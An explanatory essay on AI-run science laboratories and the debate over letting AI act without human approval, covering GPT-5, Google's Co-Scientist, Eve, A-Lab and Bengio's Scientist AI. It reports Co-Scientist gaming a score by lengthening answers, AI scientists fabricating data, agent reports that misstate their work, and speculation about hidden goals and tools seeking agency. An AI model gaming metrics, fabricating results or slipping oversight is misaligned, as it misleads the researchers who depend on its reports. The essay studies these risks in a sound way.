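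The team behind Adam's 2004 predecessor did run such a test, and random choice was one of the methods compared. The random selection in Steps 3 and 4 of the GPT-5 study isn't equivalent, because the team selected only from plates that GPT-5 had designed.

The study did not compare GPT-5 with simpler software, so it shows that GPT-5 can run a successful search, but not that it searches better. Any method would have benefited from so many experiments. Smith and colleagues believe that work at this scale and speed would have been impossible without a language model running the laboratory, but Adam made millions of measurements without one.

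GPT-5's clearest advantage over a conventional optimiser is outside the numerical search. It requested ribose and reported in writing that replicates disagreed, whereas a conventional optimiser only varies the ingredients on its list. A fair comparison would have measured how much these abilities contributed, perhaps by giving both systems the ingredients that GPT-5 had requested.

### 29,527 mixtures or 36,000

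The preprint's results section reports a total of 29,527 different mixtures on 480 plates over the campaign's six steps, but its discussion gives the total as 36,000 mixtures on more than 580 plates. OpenAI used the larger figures in its announcement.

The smaller total probably covers the six rounds, and the larger one everything the project ran. The extra 100 or so plates held about 6,500 mixtures, or 65 a plate, close to the average of 62 for the other 480. They therefore look like ordinary screening plates, not calibration runs, but the preprint does not explain what they were for. OpenAI assigns all 36,000 mixtures to the six rounds, which conflicts with the round-by-round account.

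Even the smaller total, 29,527, differs slightly from the sum of the figures for the six steps, which is 28,008. Mixtures that appeared in more than one step can't explain this, since counting them only once would make the total smaller than the sum. The discrepancy doesn't affect the cost result, but 29,527 is the better figure for what GPT-5 tested in the reported steps.

### Google's furnace

In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World* (2026), Schmidgall and a large Google team describe a version of Co-Scientist that, unlike the earlier one, connects to equipment. People supplied the research goal, as in the system Gottweis and colleagues described.

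The equipment was a furnace for chemical vapour deposition, in which heated gases react to form a thin layer on a surface. Published recipes often fail in other laboratories because small differences in the chamber, the gas flow or the position of the materials change what grows. 孙 (2026), in *一个材料科学家，敢把实验室交给AI*, interviewed Haozhe Wang, whose laboratory at Duke University grew the materials. Wang's students often said that a material needed several more months of trials.

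The researchers described their furnace and available chemicals to Gemini 3 Deep Think, a Google model designed for long reasoning. Within minutes, it chose the temperatures, gas flows, quantities and positions and translated them into machine code for the furnace. The Chinese technology outlet 机器之心 reported in its article on the paper, *惊！AI开始亲自动手做实验了* (2026), that the first attempts to grow one-molecule-thick layers of three semiconductors, molybdenum disulfide, molybdenum diselenide and tungsten disulfide, all succeeded. The laboratory had never grown the last two on that furnace, and at least five repeat runs supported the results.

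This is impressive, but we can learn little from it about closed loops, because a recipe that works the first time needs no feedback. The model adapted existing knowledge to an unfamiliar machine. Kang Wenbin of City University of Hong Kong, whom 孙 also interviewed, considers this the important difference from conventional self-driving laboratories, which reach a good recipe through many experiments. If the result holds up, he expects efficiency to improve by orders of magnitude.

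### A recipe that failed because of a leak

A harder task did need repeated experiments. The researchers wanted to make an MXene, a layered material that contains a metal and carbon or nitrogen. The usual methods use corrosive chemicals or titanium tetrachloride, a toxic liquid that reacts violently with air. Co-Scientist proposed replacing the titanium tetrachloride with hexachloroethane, a powder that is fairly stable in air.

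Co-Scientist then generated 272 candidate recipes. The researchers selected and refined some of the highest-ranked ones, and after 25 rounds of experiments they obtained a layered crystal. X-ray measurements, electron microscopy and its chemical composition all suggested that it was the intended MXene, Ti₃C₂Tₓ. Schmidgall says further experiments are needed to confirm its atomic structure. A dispute over A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, had already shown that making a crystal is a separate task from proving what it is. The yield was also low, and the material was heavily oxidised.

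When the researchers tried to repeat the synthesis, it worked only 11.5% of the time. They eventually found that oxygen was leaking into the furnace through poor seals. After they cleaned the quartz tube, replaced the seals and improved the maintenance routine, the success rate rose to 68%.

The leak would have been a serious problem for an unattended system. At a success rate of 11.5%, a good recipe would fail three times in a row about 69% of the time, compared with about 3% at a success rate of 68%. An algorithm that treated those failures as evidence against the recipe would probably discard it and look for different chemistry. People fixed the furnace because they suspected the equipment rather than the hypothesis.

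Haozhe Wang told 孙 that the work was not a closed loop in the full sense, because people were still very important. He prefers to call it a collaboration between people and machines that runs from the research goal to the data. That description fits the MXene work better than "autonomy" does. The semiconductor runs were closer to autonomous, since the model's settings went to the furnace as code, but people had defined the task and the furnace was only partly automated.

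### Predicted colonies

Google's biology experiment did not require Co-Scientist to control equipment. Engineered bacteria formed colonies whose shape changed with the concentration of the chemical IPTG. The researchers gave Co-Scientist images of colonies grown at some concentrations and asked it to predict how they would look at concentrations in between. 机器之心 reports that the predicted colonies did not differ significantly from the real ones on three of four measures of shape, but were too round on the fourth.

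Schmidgall describes this as quantitatively matching the laboratory measurements. That wording is a little strong, since the lack of a significant difference can also mean there were too few measurements to detect one. The measurements were unpublished, so the model could not have memorised them. Predictions like these might help researchers decide which concentrations to test, but Co-Scientist was used as a tool here.

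### Longer answers and invented data

Co-Scientist had more independence in computer science. The researchers asked it to design an agent that answers medical questions and took no part in the design. Co-Scientist proposed designs, wrote code, ran tests, studied the errors and revised its work. Its final agent, Agent_H, produces 28 to 48 possible answers to a question, has AI judges compare them, and then checks and shortens the winner.

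In early experiments, the scoring system did not penalise long answers enough, so Co-Scientist used the easiest way to raise the score, which was to make the answers much longer. Scores rose substantially, but medical quality did not. When the researchers added a penalty for length, much of the gain disappeared.

The paper treats this as a case of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good one once it becomes a target. Co-Scientist searched for designs that scored well, and the original score did not distinguish better answers from longer ones, so the result required no intent to deceive. People noticed the difference between better and longer answers because they knew what the score was supposed to measure.

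With the length penalty in place, Agent_H still beat six leading models on two sets of difficult medical questions. Its advantage was much smaller when three doctors compared its answers to 106 questions with Gemini 3.1 Pro's, without knowing which system had written which. Agent_H was significantly better on only one of nine criteria, reducing potential harm. Nine independent comparisons at the usual 5% threshold have about a 37% chance of producing at least one false positive, so this result needs repeating unless the analysis corrected for multiple comparisons.

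GPT-5's task was less vulnerable to this problem because its score depended on the brightness of a physical sample, which a longer explanation could not change. A physical measurement can still mislead, for example if an ingredient glows by itself, but software has fewer ways to exploit a measurement than to exploit another model's grading of a written answer.

Google's paper also examines whether an AI scientist left to make its own decisions will cheat to get attractive results. 机器之心 claims in its heading for this part that AI scientists will fabricate data for their papers. Because of this risk, Google added what it calls reliability modules to Co-Scientist. In a double-blind study, 30 experts wrote 450 reviews of papers the system had produced from start to finish. According to Schmidgall, the modules reduced hallucination and plagiarism and made the research safer.

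A reduction in fabrication is welcome but does not make the papers reliable, because one invented result can undermine a whole paper. Fabrication is also harder to catch than overlong answers, because an invented measurement can look exactly like a real one. Someone has to trace the measurement back to the experiment, and it helps if the system that writes the paper cannot alter the original data.

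### Eve with language models

*AI scientist autonomously generates and validates new biological discoveries* (Wik, 2026) describes the Chalmers study that Daniel Brunnsåker and six colleagues, including senior author Ross King, published in the *Journal of the Royal Society Interface*. The team equipped Eve, originally a drug-discovery robot, with language models and automated reasoning so that it could investigate the biology of brewer's yeast.

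People supplied knowledge about the yeast, including its genome, its metabolism and previous studies. The system used this to identify questions, form hypotheses and recommend experiments. It then evaluated the results and used them to refine its understanding. King says people are still essential for setting research priorities, interpreting the wider significance of results and providing ethical oversight.

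This design could help with the problem Adam had with the gene BCY1, where the most likely explanation was outside Adam's formal model. A language model that can also use earlier studies might suggest such an explanation, and automated reasoning could check whether it fits what biologists already know.

Wik reports "new biological discoveries with minimal human intervention" but doesn't name a gene, compound or confirmed hypothesis, or say how many tests were run. The article's headline is also more dramatic than its description, in which the system recommends experiments rather than starting them. The article is good evidence of how the team designed the system and divided the work, but it doesn't show how often the hypotheses were right or how important they were.

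### The division of decisions

On King's scale, GPT-5's campaign fits level 3, and the MXene work is closer to level 2 because researchers selected which recipes to pursue. The table leaves out Google's work on bacteria and medical questions because it involved no control of laboratory equipment. Where a team did not state who ended a campaign, the entry is inferred from how the team ran it.

| Decision or task | GPT-5 and Ginkgo | Co-Scientist and the furnace | Chalmers and Eve |
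|---|---|---|---|
| Set the question | People | People | People set the priorities; the system identified specific questions |
| Fixed the permitted actions | People, through the schema and robot protocols; GPT-5 suggested new ingredients | People, through the furnace and available chemicals | People built the system and supplied its knowledge; Wik gives no detailed limits |
| Chose the experiments | GPT-5, with automatic selection among its designs; people chose which mixtures to retest in tubes | The model for the semiconductors; people chose among Co-Scientist's MXene recipes | The system recommended them; Wik does not say whether people approved each one |
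| Handled materials | Robots, with people preparing and loading supplies and running the tube tests | People and a partly automated furnace | Automated equipment; Wik does not describe the human share |
| Repaired faults | People, after GPT-5 noticed inconsistent results | People, who found and fixed the oxygen leak | Not reported by Wik |
| Interpreted results | GPT-5 during the loop; people guided and checked its final conclusions | People judged what they had made, with help from Co-Scientist | The system evaluated the experiments; people judged their wider significance |
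| Decided when to stop | People | People | Not reported by Wik |

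## The argument over whether scientific AI should remain a tool

In the GPT-5, furnace and Eve projects, people set the overall goal and the AI took over some of the decisions below it. Some researchers think a powerful AI should take none of them and should only answer questions. Their argument has three steps:

1. Science needs answers, such as which gene makes an enzyme or which compound kills a parasite. It does not need a machine that acts.
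2. A system that only answers questions leaves every intervention in the world to a person.
3. People can therefore get most of the benefit of scientific AI with much less of the risk.

The conclusion holds only if answers are nearly as useful as actions and people judge the answers before acting on them, and critics dispute both conditions.

### Google Maps as a model

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the charity evaluator GiveWell, made an early and influential case for AI as a tool in *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)* (2012). He criticised the institute, a research organisation that hoped to make superhuman AI safe, for assuming that such an AI would be an agent.

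Karnofsky describes both a tool and an agent as starting by calculating which action would score highest on some measure. The agent then carries out that action, while the tool explains the calculation to its user, including the likely effects and the alternatives. His example of a tool was Google Maps, which scores possible routes, displays the best one and leaves the driver free to ignore it. In most software, calculating and acting are separate steps, so programmers can leave out the instruction to act. A program can use the same calculation of the best temperature for a reaction to advise a chemist or to set the heater.

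Karnofsky also answered the objection that a tool needs data and that collecting data is an action. His tool would work from the data it had and, if more would help, recommend how to get them. Once experience in a field had shown that the tool's proposals worked as intended, people could stop reviewing particular kinds of data collection. His argument therefore supports starting with tools but does not rule out going further. This is a large concession in the case of laboratories, because a tool could gradually become a self-driving lab in this way.

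### Scientist AI

Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern neural networks, wants to change how scientific AI is trained as well as what it is connected to. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) argues that today's training methods can give a model goals that nobody chose. A model trained to imitate human writing may pick up human drives such as self-preservation, and one trained with rewards may find harmful ways to earn them.

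"Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks: Can Scientist AI Offer a Safer Path?" argues that an AI needs intelligence, the means to affect the world, and goals to escape human control. The paper proposes a "Scientist AI" that would have the intelligence but no goals, and would output only probabilities. Its world model would propose theories that explain the available data, and its inference machine would use those theories to answer questions.

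The system would average the answers of different theories rather than rely on one, weighting each theory by its simplicity and by how well it predicts the data. Each extra bit needed to write a theory down halves its starting weight. Suppose theory B takes three more bits than theory A, so it starts with an eighth of A's weight. If the observed data are four times as likely under B, it ends up with half of A's weight, which gives A a probability of two-thirds and B one-third.

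A chemist then asks whether heating a mixture will create dangerous pressure. The chance is 1% under theory A and 40% under theory B. The weighted average is 14%, whereas using only the more likely theory would give 1%. The system can also use the same probabilities to find worthwhile experiments, by looking for tests where the theories predict different results, as Adam's predecessor did. It can therefore recommend experiments without wanting any particular result.

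Several features are meant to keep the system from having goals. It trains on a fixed set of data, and the training never rewards a prediction for its effects once someone uses it. It keeps no memory from one question to the next. It also treats most text as evidence about the world that it should explain rather than imitate. If someone writes in a paper that a drug is safe, the system records only that the person wrote this and treats the drug's safety as a separate question.

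In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) add a mathematical limit on the chance that training produces a dangerous predictor. They group possible predictors by distance from the ideal one and take the largest fraction of dangerous predictors in any group. The limit is that fraction multiplied by the largest factor by which training could increase it. If the fraction were one in a billion and training could increase it a thousandfold, the limit would be one in a million.

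It is hard to show that both numbers in the product are small. Bengio and colleagues give reasons to expect that they are, but no measurements. They also leave open how to convert ordinary text into the form the system needs, and their guarantee does not cover misuse, honest mistakes or agents built on top of the predictor. Scientist AI is a promising design, but its proof is conditional and no laboratory can use it yet.

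An AI without goals could still become part of an autonomous actor, as AlphaFold could, if a laboratory let its output take effect without approval. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that a user could turn such an AI into an agent by repeatedly asking it what to do next and feeding back the results. A chatbot with hidden goals is a tool in the laboratory sense if it only gives advice, but it is exactly what Bengio and colleagues worry about.

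### Whether answers are enough

In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, the writer Gwern Branwen disputes the first premise. Some data are much more informative than others, so a system that chooses what to observe next can learn more from the same number of observations. A conventional medical trial, for example, fixes the number of patients in advance. An adaptive trial can often stop after a fraction of that number, once the answer is clear, or it can assign more patients to the treatment whose effect is hardest to measure.

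Branwen also argues on logical grounds that an agent with enough experience to learn when acting is pointless should never perform worse than a tool, because it can always choose to only answer questions.

The statistical point is right, as the savings of Adam's predecessor showed. But it is a reason to let an AI choose experiments, not to let it run them without approval. A tool can recommend each experiment and wait for a person to agree. Many of Branwen's other examples are choices inside a computation, such as which part of an image to examine closely, and don't affect a laboratory. The logical argument is only about performance, because an agent that is free to do nothing could still do harm.

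The first premise therefore needs correcting. Science requires actions, because experiments are actions, but an AI can contribute by choosing experiments and leaving a person to decide whether to run them. This is slower, because the work has to wait for that person.

### Advice that nobody judges

The second premise fails if people approve whatever the AI recommends. Branwen argues that people check a tool less the more they trust it, as when drivers follow directions from a phone. The tool's summary may also leave out the one drawback its user would have cared about.

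Google Maps may be a misleading example because a bad route is easy to recognise. In the comments on *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute (SI)*, one reader argued that the greatest benefits of advanced AI would come from complicated plans that people follow without fully understanding them. Another, a systems administrator, described how tools become agents in ordinary office computing. The administrator writes a program that answers a question and, once the answers are reliable, lets the program act with as little human input as possible. Some of these programs surprise the administrator even after long experience.

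A tool AI might itself recommend being made into an agent. *Tools want to become agents* points out that a good plan uses the best resources available, including the AI. If asked for the best plan, the AI might therefore suggest putting itself in charge, even if it has no desire for power.

Bengio and colleagues reply that users could question any step in Scientist AI's explanations, as scientists question each other. They also propose asking it to predict what would happen if nobody saw the prediction, to prevent forecasts that come true only because people believe them. They suggest that a second copy of the system could estimate the chance that an answer would cause harm and withhold the answer if that chance was too high.

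The last safeguard is the most useful in a busy laboratory because it works even if the chemist never reads the explanation. It can also check the actions of other AI systems. *AI Safety* (2026) places Scientist AI inside a larger system in which agents propose actions, the predictor forecasts the consequences, and independent checks and controls cover the whole system. Used this way, Scientist AI supervises agents instead of replacing them, so it no longer supports the view that scientific AI should only answer questions.

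### What it costs to wait for a person

The strongest objection to the conclusion is economic. Branwen relies on Amdahl's law, the rule from computing that speeding up one part of a process helps only in proportion to the time that part takes. If a person's approval takes up half of each cycle, making everything else instantaneous only doubles the speed. As the AI improves, the person accounts for a growing share of the delay, and competitors who remove the person pull ahead.

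People may also stop adding anything useful. In chess, human-computer teams benefited for some years from having the human choose between moves that different programs suggested. By about 2007, according to Branwen, more and more games were decided by human mistakes, some as trivial as clicking on the wrong square.

In biology the slow step is usually the experiment. By its developers' estimate, Robin greatly shortened the work of reaching a testable idea, but the cells grew no faster. A laboratory that wants to go faster must therefore run more experiments, or run them around the clock, and that means using fewer human hands. It does not necessarily mean removing human approval, as some invented but realistic timings show:

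| Experiment | Duration | Wait for approval | Gain from removing the wait |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cell-growth test | 5 days | 1 hour | Less than 1% |
| Chemical reaction | 20 minutes | 1 hour | 4 times as fast |
| The same reaction, finishing as the staff go home | 20 minutes | 12 hours | 37 times as fast |

The case for removing the person who approves experiments gets weaker as the experiments get slower. It also depends on how many experiments there are. At one minute each, a person would have needed about 12 working weeks to approve the 29,527 mixtures in GPT-5's protein campaign. Approving the 480 plates instead, at one minute per plate, would have taken one day, but nobody can judge the roughly 60 mixtures on a plate in a minute.

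*Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik and four colleagues, 2026), a review, draws a similar contrast between fields. In mathematics, a computer can often check a candidate solution immediately and at almost no cost, so it makes sense to generate huge numbers of them. A biomedical test is slow and expensive, and its result may settle only part of the question. The review envisages AI that continuously reassesses hypotheses as results arrive and records which hypothesis led to each result, while scientists choose which experiments to pursue. This division of work is sensible when a test takes months, because a day of a scientist's thought adds little delay. It would suit QuEra's laser much less well, because an agent there could complete hundreds of cycles in a night.

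Competition could still push people out even where they are worth keeping. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, from the website If Anyone Builds It, says that AI companies build agents because users want them and they make business sense. It also argues that training AI systems to be more effective tends to make them behave more like agents, whatever their developers intended. Karnofsky considered the race for power in 2012 and argued that anyone reckless enough to release a dangerous agent would probably not apply a theory of safe agents either, so the remedy was security measures to stop such people.

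Bengio and colleagues accept that profit and national rivalry favour agents, and they see international coordination as the only real solution. They hope that governments will find it easier to agree on limits if a safer kind of AI can supply many of the same benefits. That is plausible, but it depends on Scientist AI performing well enough to be an attractive alternative, and nobody has yet shown that it can.

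They object mainly to general-purpose AI that can pursue goals across almost any task. They say that an agent with specialised knowledge and limited equipment might be safe enough to operate, and one of their examples is a drug-discovery robot, so Eve would qualify. A laboratory can therefore accept their argument and still let an optimiser run overnight.

### What working scientists want

Le Cong, an associate professor at Stanford University and co-founder of LabOS, told the biotechnology news outlet GEN that the self-driving laboratory is a bad idea. He wants scientists to set the objectives and constraints, manage the risks and interpret the results, while AI carries out the experiments. He worries that an AI left to interpret everything will start making things up, and that people already trust these systems too much.

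Cong calls AI "simply a tool", but he would let it do a lot without asking permission. He compares it to a driverless car whose passenger chooses only the destination, and cites a crash rate for such cars 68% lower than for human drivers. A car that steers itself is an autonomous actor, and so is an AI that runs an approved protocol and adjusts the equipment as it goes. He objects instead to AI that chooses the goal or decides what the results mean. The car comparison supports his objection to AI interpreting results, because it may take an expert to tell whether an experiment measured the right thing, while a passenger can see whether the car has arrived.

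He also recommends telling the AI that any action not in the protocol needs human approval. This is a good rule, but after the laser-diode experiment it seems safer to build it into the software that controls the equipment.

King wants machines to complete the whole cycle of research. He writes that any break in the cycle returns the system to being a tool, but this is part of his definition of an AI scientist, not a claim that tools are safer or better. He argues that science suits AI because nature, unlike an opponent in business or war, does not try to deceive the investigator. But he also warns that AI scientists could automate error and connect their reasoning directly to dangerous physical actions. His design therefore includes a component that controls permissions, and the system should request help with problems outside the area where it has proved reliable.

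Bisht, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Agentic AI Scientists Are Not Built For Autonomous Scientific Discovery*, doubt that present designs can do what King wants. They make an exception for fields such as mathematics, where software can check the answer quickly. In the natural sciences, they identify four problems:

- People choose questions that suit AI, which favours whatever is easy to measure.
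- Published papers leave out failed experiments and practical knowledge, such as which chemicals vary between suppliers.
- Training models to give answers that people prefer pushes them towards conventional ideas.
- Most tests of scientific AI reward a single correct prediction, while real research takes months and changes direction.

To test the third point, they asked 12 models from four providers to propose hypotheses that would extend 102 published papers. Ten hypotheses from a single model contained the equivalent of 2.9 distinct ideas for the materials-science papers and 2.6 for the biology papers. Using one hypothesis from each of ten models raised these figures to only 3.6 and 3.1. A laboratory that consults several models for a range of opinions may get much less variety than it expects.

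This is useful evidence, but showing that the models are less varied than people would also require hypotheses from ten scientists who had read the same papers. It also does not show that preference training caused the similarity, because the models probably learned from much of the same literature.

Bisht and colleagues also cite an analysis of more than 25,000 agent runs, in which agents ignored evidence in 68% of cases and changed their beliefs after a refutation in only 26%. Those figures are a good reason to keep a scientist involved in interpreting results, but they describe particular agents, and better ones could improve on them. Bisht and colleagues still consider autonomous AI scientists a goal worth pursuing, partly because expert judgement is scarce. One of their remedies is to train models on failed experiments, which self-driving laboratories are well placed to supply because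 they can record every run.

In *Position*, Emami, Willard and colleagues (2026) argue that researchers pay too much attention to what AI can do alone. They want studies to treat the scientist and the agent as one system and to measure how well they work together. Of the 19 systems they classify, seven take human feedback mainly after the work is finished, when it is too late to prevent a wasted experiment.

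They also tested whether an agent knows when to ask for help. An agent based on GPT-5-mini attempted ten computer-based research tasks under three conditions:

| Condition | Questions asked | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| No way to ask a person | 0 | 0.39 |
| Could ask, and was encouraged to | 1 | 0.36 |
| Had to ask before every action | 92 | 0.24 |

The important result is that the agent asked only one question in the second condition, because an approval system that relies on the agent to ask is useless if it never does. The fall in the score is harder to interpret, because no scientist answered the questions. The agent interrupted its work to ask them and received only an automatic message telling it to continue.

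Evidence on collaboration between people and AI is mixed. Emami and colleagues cite research finding that people and AI together rarely outperform the better of the two alone. Bisht and colleagues cite a controlled study in which collaboration produced the best scientific work and quality fell under full automation. In one case Emami and colleagues describe, Gemini 3 Pro drafted a mathematical paper and an expert corrected a false assumption in one of its steps. Someone without that expertise might have approved the mistake.

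### Ability and permission

Much of this debate conflates what AI can do with what people should allow it to do. Bisht and colleagues mainly discuss ability, so better models could resolve their objections. But progress strengthens Bengio's argument, since a more capable agent with the wrong goals could do more damage. Cong argues both that AI lacks scientists' practical knowledge, which may change, and that people should govern the risks, which he would presumably still believe if AI gained that knowledge.

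Ability can even be a reason to refuse permission. An AI that is very good at designing viruses should have less freedom to order DNA than one that is bad at it. A laboratory can also reasonably let a mediocre system act when its mistakes would do little harm. Genentech's agent made foam while it was learning to pipette, but this probably wasted only some solution and time.

Experiments could settle several of the disagreements about ability:

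| Disagreement | A useful test |
|---|---|
| Does acting without approval lead to better discoveries, or only faster ones? | Give the same model the same number of experiments, with and without an approval step |
| Do scientists improve the AI's decisions? | Compare scientists alone, AI alone and both together, and count the scientists' time as a cost |
| Does AI narrow the range of hypotheses? | Compare models with scientists who read the same papers, and compare models before and after preference training |
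| Can an AI without goals compete with agents? | Build a Scientist AI and give both the same research problems |

Hidden goals would be much harder to test for. An AI that shows no sign of one may not have one, or it may have recognised the test. This is why Bengio and colleagues put so much effort into an argument about training instead of relying on observed behaviour.

Better evidence would not settle how much risk is acceptable, so people who agree on every experimental result could still disagree about whether to let an AI start an experiment itself. Bengio and colleagues invoke the precautionary principle, which calls for great caution when a possible harm is catastrophic and its probability is unknown. Someone who gives more weight to patients waiting for a treatment might accept a greater risk in return for faster research.

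## What changes in research practice when AI runs the experiments

An AI that starts its own experiments can produce results faster than people can check them. This happened at A-Lab, a robotic materials laboratory in Berkeley, California. Its robots ran the experiments for its best-known paper in 17 days, and its scientists took more than two years to correct it.

### A-Lab's 41 compounds

A-Lab makes inorganic powders by heating other powders together. Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues (2023), in *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of novel materials*, introduced it in the journal *Nature*. The team chose target compounds that calculations predicted would be stable, and the laboratory worked through them in a closed loop:

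1. A model trained on published recipes proposes up to five recipes for a target, by analogy with similar materials. Another model proposes the furnace temperature.
2. Robot arms mix and heat the powders, then grind the product.
3. An X-ray instrument measures the product. Crystals deflect X-rays at particular angles, so the measurement is a pattern of peaks.
4. Software estimates which compounds the powder contains and how much of each.
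5. If the target makes up no more than half of the powder, an algorithm uses the failed reactions to propose a better recipe.

A-Lab was an autonomous actor because nobody had to approve its individual experiments. Chemistry World (2024) reports that it ran 21 experiments a day and that the team claimed 41 new compounds from 58 targets, a success rate of 71%. In *Move over ChatGPT, here come AI-generated crystals* (Dairaghi, 2026), Basita Das, a materials scientist at MIT, says a chemist might produce one or two materials in five years.

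### What the X-ray patterns showed

Robert Palgrave, a chemist at University College London, raised serious objections on social media soon after the paper appeared. He then worked through the data with Leslie Schoop of Princeton University and others. Their paper, *Challenges in High-Throughput Inorganic Materials Prediction and Autonomous Synthesis* (Leeman, Liu and colleagues, 2024), concluded that A-Lab had made no new materials.

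The dispute is mostly about how atoms share positions in a crystal. In a compound of magnesium and nickel, for example, each metal has its own positions if the crystal is ordered, while the two are scattered at random over the same positions if it is disordered. The database that supplied A-Lab's targets contained only ordered structures, because disorder is hard to calculate. Many targets were therefore ordered versions of compounds that chemists had already made in disordered form, and A-Lab's products would be new only if their atoms were actually ordered.

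Atomic ordering often changes a compound's X-ray pattern. In Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, which chemists reported in a disordered form in 1995, ordering the magnesium and nickel should raise one peak from 33% to 59% of the height of the tallest. In A-Lab's sample, that peak was much too low for the ordered structure.

Leeman and colleagues found four kinds of error in the 36 compounds that the team had classed as full successes:

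| Error | Compounds affected |
|---|---|
| The calculated pattern fits the measured one very poorly | 18 |
| The structure in the fit is not the one that the calculations predicted | 8 |
| Nothing shows that the atoms are ordered, and chemists already knew a disordered version | 24 |
| The identification is right, but the compound was already in the literature | 3 |

At least one error affected 35 of the 36 compounds. Five were close relatives of Naples yellow, a pigment the ancient Egyptians used.

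X-rays alone could not have settled every case. Tin and antimony scatter X-rays almost equally, so ordered and disordered crystals containing both give nearly identical patterns. Leeman and colleagues also object to A-Lab testing its results by looking for evidence that the target was present. A chemist should also ask whether known compounds made from the same ingredients could explain the pattern. For one of the tin compounds, a mixture of two known materials fitted the data well.

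Gerbrand Ceder, who runs A-Lab, replied on LinkedIn in December 2023 with extra data that he said confirmed the compounds. He agreed that a person could analyse the patterns better, but said the aim was to show what an autonomous laboratory could achieve. That aim is a reasonable defence of the laboratory as an experiment in automation, but it does not support the claim that the compounds were new, because their novelty does not depend on whether a person or a machine analysed them.

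### The correction

*Nature* published the correction in January 2026, according to Dairaghi. In *Author Correction*, Szymanski, Rendy and colleagues explain that "new" had meant new to the prediction platform, not necessarily new to science. They removed one compound because it had been in the software's training data by mistake, which left 40 successes from 57 targets. They then analysed the patterns by hand and judged four more compounds inconclusive, which lowered the total to 36 out of 57, or 63%. Outside reviewers checked the new analysis.

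Dairaghi gives the misidentification rate as 12%, which appears to count all five removed compounds. Four out of 40 is 10%, and even that requires counting "inconclusive" as "wrong".

The correction does not resolve the critics' main objection. The paper, now called *An autonomous laboratory for the accelerated synthesis of inorganic materials*, counts a synthesis as successful if it produces either an ordered or a partly disordered version of the target. The 36 successes are therefore not 36 new materials. The critics examined a different set of 36, which included two compounds that people had helped to finish. A-Lab can make many of the compounds people ask for, but it is doubtful whether any of them was a discovery.

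The corrected paper also shows that the closed loop of learning from failed experiments added only six of the 36 compounds. Recipes based on the literature produced the other 30.

The PubMed Central copy of the corrected paper still has a summary line crediting A-Lab with 41 novel compounds from 58 targets. The underlying mistake has recurred elsewhere. Juelsholt (2026) reports in *Continued challenges in high-throughput materials predictions* that MatterGen, Microsoft's system for proposing new materials, predicted compounds that were in its training data, and that such tools often misclassify known disordered materials as new ordered ones.

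### A-Lab since the dispute

Some of the same scientists have since written software that looks for rival explanations, which addresses the criticism that A-Lab looked only for its target. *Dara* (Fei, McDermott and colleagues, 2025) describes a program that starts with single known compounds and adds others, up to five by default, as long as the fit to the X-ray pattern improves. It reports every combination that fits well, so if a mixture of known materials explains the pattern as well as a new one does, a chemist sees both and can choose a further test.

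A new version of the laboratory can handle materials that air would spoil because it works inside a glovebox, a sealed, nitrogen-filled cabinet with built-in gloves for people to reach in. In *Agentic LLM Reasoning in a Self-Driving Laboratory* (Fei, Rendy and colleagues, 2026), agents based on GPT-5 searched for lithium compounds that might work in solid-state batteries. One agent looked for odd results, proposed an explanation and designed an experiment to test it. Another looked for trends across many samples and applied them to untried compositions. Because the agents had separate jobs, the team could trace each experiment to the kind of reasoning behind it.

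The laboratory made and measured 352 samples. Of the first 75 that the agents proposed, 1.33% had both good conductivity and high purity, compared with 5.33% of the last 75. Fei and colleagues call this a fourfold increase, but the number of successful samples rose only from one to four. Even if the true success rate never changed, chance would put at least four of the five successes in the later group about 18% of the time, so this is too little data to show that the agents were learning.

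### Seeing, attributing and repeating the work

*The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (Mo, 2026), a paper at the machine-learning conference ICML, argues that AI agents undermine the way scientists check each other's work. A scientist who doubts a colleague's result can ask how the colleague got it, and the colleague will usually answer carefully because a false answer could damage their career. An agent has no career to protect, and its account of what it did may not match what actually led to the result.

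Mo describes three failures that follow:

- **People cannot see what happened.** An agent may run for weeks and make thousands of decisions, more than any supervisor could follow.
- **People cannot say who was responsible for each part.** If the result is wrong, nobody can sanction the agent, and the humans involved may not understand the decision that caused the error.
- **People cannot repeat the work.** A company may change a model without announcing it. Even an unchanged model can give different answers to the same request, and a small change of wording can alter its behaviour.

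Mo expects the gap between scientific output and people's ability to check it to grow quickly. The length of tasks agents can complete has doubled every four to seven months. At that rate, it would grow by a factor of roughly 250 to 30,000 over five years. This calculation assumes that output grows in step with task length and that the ability to check it does not grow at all. It shows that the problem could become serious, but it is a weak forecast.

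Checking can also improve. Mo warns that using AI to check AI only moves the problem, because someone must then check the checker. That warning applies well to a language model reviewing another language model's work, but less to a program like Dara, which follows a fixed procedure and shows the chemist each fit.

Mo's three failures apply only partly to A-Lab. Outsiders could see the X-ray patterns and used them to find the errors, and it was clear who had written the paper. The main failure was in interpretation, and it would have been just as wrong if a person had made it. Automation meant there were dozens of compounds to interpret at once.

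### What the remedies would have caught

Mo's main remedy is software that records the work as it happens. This provenance record would link each result to the data, materials, decisions and instrument actions behind it. If someone later found a mistake in one measurement, the system would flag every conclusion that depended on it. The record should also include the exact model, its settings and its instructions.

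A person could not read all of this, so Mo proposes three levels of review. Software would check everything for basic errors, people would inspect a random sample and anything suspicious, and experts would examine the most important claims in full. Mo also wants each paper to name the person who verified each AI contribution.

Checking even a small sample would have helped at A-Lab. Half of the 36 compounds that Leeman and colleagues examined had very poor fits. A chemist who checked five of them at random would have had about a 98% chance of seeing at least one very poor fit.

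Bisht and colleagues recommend preregistration, which means recording a hypothesis and the planned test before running the experiment. An AI could file each hypothesis automatically in a public database, with much less effort than a person would need. For Mg₃MnNi₃O₈, the entry could have given the ordered structure and the height of the peak that would confirm it. But an agent could also register thousands of hypotheses and publicise the few that succeed by luck, so preregistration helps only if readers also count the failures.

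An older safeguard is to repeat an experiment on different equipment. This would have helped with Google's crystal-growing furnace, where an air leak ruined most attempts to repeat a recipe, because a second furnace would probably not have had the same leak. It would have helped A-Lab little, because another laboratory would probably have made the same disordered powder, and the same software would have misread it.

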